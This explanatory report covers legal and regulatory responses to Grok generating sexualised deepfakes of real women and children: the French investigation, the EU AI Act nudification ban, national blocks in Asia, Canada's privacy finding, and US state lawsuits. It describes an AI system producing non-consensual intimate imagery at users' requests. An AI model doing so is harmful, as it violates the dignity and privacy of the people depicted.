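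On 3 February investigators searched X's offices in Paris with the help of Europol, the EU's police agency. The investigation covers several subjects, so the search does not show how strong the evidence about the images is. However, the prosecutors may now have X's internal records, which the counts and tests could not provide.

Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April, and called other X staff as witnesses. Musk did not attend. The prosecutors' office told the BBC that the absence of those summoned was "not an obstacle to continuing the investigation". Prosecutors were therefore still gathering evidence three months after Altman's post.

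Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report of 21 March that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy over deepfakes to inflate X's value. This would be more serious than negligence, because Musk would have acted intentionally for financial gain.

The rise in Grok app downloads and Musk's jokes about the trend are consistent with the theory. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, so the value of Musk's companies mattered a great deal that year. But an owner who enjoys attention would have behaved the same way, and the controversy also brought bans, lawsuits and Apple's threat to remove the app. To prove the theory, prosecutors would need evidence of what Musk planned, such as messages, not just evidence that he gained from the attention.

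### What the EU's nudification ban adds

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or CSAM. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal to amend the Act, published in November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents national governments, introduced a version in March 2026, and the European Parliament added its own. Digital Watch's *Europe aims to tighten AI rules and personal data standards* links the proposed ban to the Grok scandal. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May. The EU drafted, passed and began applying it in less time than the Commission has so far spent on its DSA investigation.

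*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban. For adults, it covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular depiction. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

A company breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the rule if three conditions are met:

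1. The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that outcome without significant technical changes to the system.
3. The company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This second route is the relevant one for Grok. A general chatbot not built for nudification can still fall under the ban if ordinary users can repeatedly get such pictures from it and its developer has not done enough to stop them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions abuse detection and safe prompt design as examples of safeguards.

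The word "reproducible" will probably lead to arguments like the one in Amsterdam over whether the companies could repeat Offlimits' result. A single success may not be enough under the ban. A trial with dozens of requests, like Reuters', would be much stronger evidence, provided the pictures met the legal definition.

The ban goes further than the DSA. It applies to the maker of an AI system, however small, whether or not anyone posts the result on a large platform, so it can cover standalone Grok. It also makes it unlawful to offer a system without adequate safeguards, while the DSA requires X to consider risks in advance but leaves it some choice in how to reduce them. The maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

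The AI Act's ban covers less than the DSA. Its text refers to intimate parts and explicit activities but does not specifically mention swimwear. A picture of a woman in a transparent bikini could well be covered, but an ordinary bikini edit, the kind of picture that started the scandal, may not be. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, may clarify this. The ban also applies mainly to companies. Someone using a chatbot for private purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act, so punishing individual users is still a matter for national criminal law, as it is in Britain.

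### The objection that existing law was enough

X already had to assess and reduce Grok's risks, and Vergnolle thinks the EU should have enforced that duty vigorously instead of adding provisions. Her view has some support, because a new prohibition will not help if the authorities take years to apply it. The Commission had the power to act against X throughout the surge, and it still has not said whether X broke the law.

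Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of deepfakes of members of the European Parliament. They say existing rules apply only after the harm is done, depend on victims to find and report the pictures, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often outside Europe. They add that EU law sets no deadline for removing such pictures, while the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

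They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members, and their headline result is that about one in six of the women is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But they found manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, live on a site. Many of the others appeared in search results that might not lead to a picture, or on pages that displayed their name and portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. Those pages are abusive even without a fake nude.

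Vergnolle is right about Grok's public account on X. X is one of the largest platforms, so the DSA required it to consider the danger before launch, whether or not a victim had complained. There has been no decision, however. The DSA's strongest duties are a poor fit for standalone Grok and the small sites that Shultz and colleagues studied, so the ban fills a gap there.

Much will depend on how the ban is enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of the ban's first day. Only one site, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research.

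One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but small sites will be difficult to deter. For small companies the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so a site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000, and the authorities would first have to find its owner. The Commission has started with companies it can easily identify, sending formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep nudification tools from spreading through their services. None of the coverage of the ban's first days mentions a similar request to xAI.

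## Government action in Asia, North America and elsewhere

When Altman posted his remark on 20 January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were blocking Grok. Their governments had acted within about two weeks of the first news reports, whereas Ofcom would have needed a court's approval to block X in Britain. By 20 January, Canada and California had also opened investigations, Malaysia had announced legal action, and India and Japan had demanded changes from X. The last of the three blocks ended on 1 February. Of the investigations, only Canada's appears to have produced a published finding.

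### The three blocks

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, because of the risk of AI-generated pornography. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity, and the security of citizens". Officials also summoned X executives. Indonesia conditionally restored access on 1 February, after X wrote to the ministry describing steps to prevent misuse.

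Malaysia followed by blocking Grok on 11 January. Its communications regulator had already warned that making or sending such sexualised images was an offence under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits using a network to transmit obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content. The regulator called the block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for content involving women and children. On 13 January the authorities announced legal action against X and xAI, saying the companies had not adequately dealt with the problem after receiving notices about it. Malaysia lifted the block on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome of the legal action.

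The Philippine government blocked Grok on 16 January, citing the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. It restored access on 21 January, the day after Altman's post, because xAI had committed to removing specific tools that raised child safety concerns. This was the most concrete of the three commitments, since anyone who knew which tools xAI meant could check whether it had removed them.

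There is little evidence on whether xAI kept its word. Tests by Reuters and CBS News in late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, suggest that xAI had not fixed Grok everywhere. But neither outlet tested it in Southeast Asia, where xAI may have applied stricter settings, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test from any of the three countries.

Like X's geoblock, a national block does not protect people from users in other countries. It also leaves up the pictures already on X and prevents harmless uses of Grok. Its main value is leverage. Each government got some kind of commitment within 5 to 22 days, but gave up that leverage before anyone could have known whether the new safeguards would last.

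### Demands from India and Japan, and complaints in Australia and Brazil

Instead of blocking Grok, India threatened X's legal protection from liability for its users' posts. Indian law gives platforms this protection only if they carry out certain due diligence duties. In a notice that the Times of India reported on 3 January, the IT ministry accused X of neglecting those duties under the Information Technology Act and its rules. The ministry demanded a report on what X was doing to stop people from making or sharing obscene, nude and sexually explicit content with Grok or xAI's other services. X replied, but by 8 January the government was not fully satisfied and was likely to ask for a step-by-step account of the changes, according to newspaper reports that Hendrix and Jahangir collected.

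Japan had a much weaker law, the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties. On 9 January, the Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. It suggested that it might issue non-binding guidance under the Act if nothing changed. A week later, the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had still not answered.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner had been receiving complaints about Grok's images since late 2025, most of them about pictures of adults. The office said in January that it was still assessing the complaints and would use its powers if necessary. In Brazil, the consumer organisation IDEC asked the federal government on 12 January to suspend Grok, and a member of Congress, Erika Hilton, reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority.

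### Canada's finding against X and xAI

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, opened complaints against X and xAI on 15 January and published his finding on 11 June. He concluded that both companies had broken the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for private businesses. The finding covers the Grok account, the private chat on X and standalone Grok, including the part of the service that Ofcom said it could not investigate.

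One breach was of the law's Principle 4.3, which requires a company to have a person's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses information about them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a picture of an identifiable person is personal information even if what it shows never happened. Consent had to be explicit because sexualised deepfakes are sensitive, unexpected and potentially very harmful. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining such consent.

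X and xAI argued that they had no duty under PIPEDA to seek consent, because the user collected and used the information by typing the request, and did so for a personal or artistic purpose. Dufresne answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business. The private lawsuits involve essentially the same dispute over whether the user or the company is responsible. Dufresne decided it against the companies, but his reasoning applies only to privacy law and does not bind an American court.

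The other breach was of section 5(3), which limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Dufresne accepted that X and xAI had a genuine business interest in offering an image tool, but not that this interest extended to a tool that could make sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. He also thought the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost and still offered image editing.

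Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources. He described the Center for Countering Digital Hate's three million images as deepfakes, though the group had not established that they were. He took no position on the number, and his conclusions do not depend on it. X told him that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for standalone Grok.

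A privacy impact assessment sets out how a product could affect people's privacy and what the business will do about the risks. X had assessed Aurora, the image model of December 2024, but did not update the assessment to cover Imagine until March 2026. In the update, X cited the events of late December as evidence that its incident-handling procedure worked. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the Grok account, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach existing functions. Dufresne objected that a picture posted automatically in a public thread affects its subject differently from one made in private.

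xAI had considered that somebody might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the risk from the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as "low", and it did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. This is better evidence about the company's thinking than most of the anonymous accounts from former staff, because xAI wrote the assessment itself. It points to a company that saw the danger and badly underestimated it, rather than one that set out to produce such pictures.

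The companies' answers also fill gaps in the chronology. The Grok account could edit pictures from about April 2025, which explains how people were publicly asking it to undress women by May. The "Edit image" button arrived on 23 and 24 December. X and xAI said they began investigating on 28 December, three days before Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. He may not have known about the investigation, but people at his companies were already treating the matter as a crisis when he joked about it. xAI introduced its first technical restrictions on 8 January, and Dufresne considered that response too slow.

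### What the companies agreed to, and what Canada can enforce

Dufresne's toughest recommendation was that X and xAI should immediately suspend Imagine on all their products until they could show him that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that a suspension was not warranted. They also disputed his conclusions and maintained that they were taking all reasonable steps. But besides the annual independent audit, which will cover all three services, they agreed:

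- to develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products;

- to document that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes, and do not just respond to incidents;
- to report on their progress with clearer warnings, better reporting systems and more testing before release.

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. Dufresne classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved.

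The Privacy Commissioner of Canada can do little if the companies break these promises. Current law gives him no power to issue orders, and he has asked Parliament for that power and for the ability to impose fines (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). He can ask the Federal Court for an order, but that takes time, so the companies could reject the suspension without immediate penalty. Some of the promised documents are due within six months of the companies receiving the finding, or around 11 December if they received it on publication, so the most important deadlines had not yet passed by early December.

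The day before the finding, the Canadian government introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and chatbots. It has also promised to modernise the privacy law.

### "Nearly nude" images in Canadian criminal law

Canada changed its criminal law more quickly. Until 2026, the offence of distributing an intimate image without consent did not apply to deepfakes. Bill C-16 was meant to include them, but its original version covered only images of people who were nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. According to paNOW's *MPs amend bill criminalizing sexual deepfakes to include ‘nearly nude’ images* (2026), experts warned that many of Grok's images, such as edits that put women in see-through bikinis, might not be covered.

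Andrew Lawton, a Conservative member of the House of Commons, proposed adding "nearly nude" to the bill, and the justice committee agreed. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the bill did not define the phrase. The committee rejected a wider amendment by Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party to include sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as those of women in transparent swimsuits or covered in blood or bruises.

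The bill became law on 18 June, and most of it came into force on 18 July (Department of Justice Canada, *Protecting Victims Act*, 2026). The maximum sentence for the offence rose from five years to ten. The final text expressly includes pictures made with AI that people would be likely to mistake for a real recording of the person (Government of Canada, *Protecting Victims Act*, 2026).

Fortin had a point, because a transparent bikini probably makes someone "nearly nude" but an ordinary one may not, and judges will have to decide. The picture must also look real, and Rosel Kim, a lawyer at the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, asked whether the survivor or the police would judge that. A fake posted directly beneath the original photograph might fool nobody and still humiliate the woman in it. The offence covers only distributing or threatening to distribute a picture, so someone who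 makes one of an adult with standalone Grok and keeps it to himself does not commit it.

### What the Take It Down Act covers

American federal law covers fewer of the pictures. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The criminal offence applied throughout the surge, but the removal duty became enforceable only in May 2026, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

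Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the Act, wrote in January that the Grok images were "a clear violation of my legislation". He was probably wrong about most of the public pictures. The Act uses a definition from an earlier federal law, under which a picture of an adult is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, the anus or a woman's nipples, sexually explicit conduct, or sexual fluids on or from the person's body. The Act does not cover an ordinary bikini edit, which shows none of these things, and a transparent bikini is a borderline case. However, the Act could cover a picture of a fully dressed woman with sexual fluids added to her face.

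The Act also does little about private use. It criminalises publishing the picture or threatening to, and its removal duty applies to services that mainly host what users post. That duty therefore covers X, but probably not a picture that stays inside standalone Grok. The Act doesn't give the person depicted a right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases. Sexual pictures of children can also fall under separate federal laws on CSAM. In January, a Justice Department official said the department would enforce those laws aggressively.

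### California's investigation and the letter from the states

No federal regulator had formally responded by mid-January, and the states acted first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, the first by any American state, according to *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026). The governor, Gavin Newsom, had publicly called for one that day.

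Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit pictures of people who had not consented and any sexual images of children. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the laws he relied on, including the state's rules on deepfakes, CSAM and unfair business practices. He gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing, so the deadline had not passed when Altman posted. The letter was a warning rather than a court order, so xAI could not be fined simply for ignoring it.

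Bonta could use a new California law that, since 1 January, has allowed public prosecutors to sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person depicted suffered actual harm, and a website that fails to comply within 30 days risks a penalty of $25,000 per violation (CalMatters, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, said it was designed for what was happening on X.

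The law protects people depicted nude or in sexual acts, so it covers the explicit pictures more clearly than the bikini edits. Sam Dordulian, a former sex crimes prosecutor who represents victims of deepfakes, told CalMatters that existing laws also require distribution. One of his clients, a nanny, alleges that the father of the children she looked after made sexual pictures of her from her Instagram photographs. She found them on his iPad, and because he had apparently not distributed them, she has to rely on claims such as negligence and emotional distress.

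The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that in mid-February Bonta was still seeking confirmation that xAI had stopped, and that his office was in talks with the company. He was also setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable. As of early December, California does not appear to have sued xAI over the images or announced a settlement.

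A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, asking how it would prevent Grok from making non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, remove what it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. Their demand expressly included pictures of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothes or suggestive poses, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*. This was considerably more than the Take It Down Act requires, and xAI had no general legal duty to agree. Letting users control editing would have helped people who post their own photographs on X, but not someone whose picture a stranger uploads.

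On 13 January, eight US senators asked about "bikini" and "non-nude" images. They wrote to other AI companies as well as X (National Law Review, *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI*, 2026).

### Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon

Consumer protection law lets governments sue over whether a company misled or mistreated its customers, without having to settle which pictures count as intimate. The city of Baltimore sued xAI on this basis on 25 March. Virginia and Oregon brought separate but similar cases against SpaceX, X and related companies on 23 November.

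Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". He is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of profits, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The total could be very large if a court counted each picture as a violation, but the state would have to prove the number of violations at trial.

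Both states draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so most of what they allege was already public. Some of Virginia's better evidence comes from xAI's published instructions to Grok. According to the complaint, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. This is a risky assumption for a system that can make sexual images, even though it is true of ordinary English.

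Jones also calls X's statements about its January restrictions false or misleading, because users could still make the same pictures with standalone Grok. X can reply that it promised to stop edits by the Grok account and did not mention the app. Virginia would then have to persuade the court that consumers reasonably understood the announcement more broadly. Many news reports described the announcement simply as a ban on Grok undressing people, which may help the state.

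His claim that xAI abandoned industry standards is easier to challenge. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products so that they could not make sexualised images, but WIRED found in December 2025 that people were getting bikini pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini. The contrast between xAI and other developers is much stronger for nudity, which xAI advertised through Spicy mode.

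The company usually replies with an automated email, but it answered these suits with a statement, quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). In it, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. The company still blamed users, although its tone had changed since January, as *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) notes. None of the three consumer cases appears to have reached a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

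### Pressure on Apple and Google

On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores for violating the stores' rules on sexual exploitation and illegal content. Campaigners calling themselves Get Grok Gone sent both companies similar letters on 15 January, arguing that xAI's new restrictions were not enough.

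Senators cannot order an app store to remove an app, but Apple can remove one whenever it decides that the developer has broken its terms, which made its private threat in January credible. Apple rejected xAI's first update, so it must have checked what xAI had changed. None of the three governments that lifted their blocks is known to have done this. But Apple does not have to publish its tests or explain what it found acceptable.
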